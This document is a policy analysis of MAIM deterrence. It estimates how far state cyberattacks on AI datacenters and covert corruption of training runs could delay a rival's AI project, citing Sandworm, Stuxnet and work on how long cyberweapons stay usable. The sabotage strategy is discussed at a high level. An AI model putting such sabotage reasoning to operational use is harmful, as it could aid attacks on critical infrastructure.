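Suppose a project spreads its work evenly over four sites and an attack closes one for a month. The project loses a quarter of a month's work, or about a week. To delay it by six months, the attackers would have to keep that site closed for two years or close all four for six months. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, so a week's delay would hardly affect the gap.

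Longer closures would probably require physical damage to equipment that is slow to replace. PitchBook's investor note *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) says that constructing the shell of a very large data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months, which is a rough upper limit on the time needed to rebuild one if power is available. But attacks that reliably cause physical destruction take the longest to prepare. The quick methods mostly produce short outages, so a state can't expect an attack prepared in two months, as Sandworm's was, to delay a project by a year.

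MIRI's essay cites Stuxnet as an example of limited damage, since it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. But Langner thinks the attackers deliberately kept the damage low, which weakens this evidence. The essay argues more persuasively that a large computing project may use different kinds of hardware under different operators, who could find an attack and contain it before it reached most of the machines, by switching off the power if necessary.

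#### Spoiling the training run

Covert sabotage of the training itself could set a project back more than an outage would, because the developers might continue for weeks without knowing anything was wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even normal training runs are unpredictable, which would help hide an attack. MIRI's essay replies that developers track a model's performance closely and can go back to the last good copy. Both are probably right about some attacks. Developers should notice large effects more easily, while small ones may not delay the project much.

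If the developers find the problem after three weeks, they lose about three weeks of work, plus the time needed to find the cause. If they never find it, they may lose the whole run, which could be months of work. They would still have their chips and staff and could start again.

An article in Small Wars Journal argues that Sandworm's attacks on the Ukrainian grid provide a template for corrupting AI training. It says Sandworm did not tamper with the grid in real time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2015 attack, when hackers opened the breakers themselves through the dispatchers' screens. The general approach of entering quietly, learning the system and turning it against its owner does apply to AI training, but the preparation times don't, because Sandworm could rely on protocols and substations that stay the same for years, whereas training software changes constantly. Fast16 is a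 better precedent because its developers had to keep up with new software versions.

### A threat that nobody can inspect

MAIM can deter a rival only if the rival believes, before any attack, that the other side has a working weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to be common knowledge. A state could prove that its nuclear weapons worked by testing one, and the test didn't help other states stop the next one. A hacker who proves that he has access to a data centre's cooling controls, however, also shows the operator where to look for the intrusion.

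Hall and Rowe's *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* explains that a cyberweapon works only while the flaw it exploits still exists, so it usually stays usable for only a short time. The victim needs time to detect the attack, find the flaw and repair it, but an openly announced threat would give the victim a reason to start searching at once. Smeets's *A Matter of Time* argues that this short life benefits great powers and may help explain why states use cyberweapons less than they use hacking for espionage. A state with twenty footholds might expose one to show that its threat is real, but a state with only one would risk losing its sole means of attack.

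A state could instead demonstrate its skill on somebody else's equipment or rely on its record of past attacks. Some analysts thought the 2016 blackout in Kyiv might have been a demonstration. Such attacks prove that a state is capable in general, but the rival can still hope that its own data centres are different. Documents stolen from the rival would be more specific evidence, but they prove only that someone got in, not that a payload exists. A state without a weapon could make the same threats as a state with one, so the rival has good reason to suspect a bluff.

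A state planning sabotage can't be sure its own weapon will work either. Wildeford and Delaney think a state that lacks confidence in its attack can't credibly threaten to use it, particularly against a nuclear power. They point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might then prefer to risk American superiority in AI rather than attack.

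Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on anyone knowing who carried out the attack, because repeated failures delay a project whoever causes them. That is true of sabotage, but if a rival doubts that the weapon works, it will go ahead with its project, and the attack will have to succeed. MAIM would then need a much more reliable weapon than if the threat alone were enough to deter the rival.

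A state may believe the threat of sabotage and still continue its project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the state to divert money and effort from research to protecting its project.

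Demonstrating a cyber weapon could also leave the attacker unable to use it. If a state revealed its only foothold and needed eight months to regain access and prepare another attack, a six-month warning would run out before it could strike. The rival would know this, and those eight months would be the safest time for it to push ahead.
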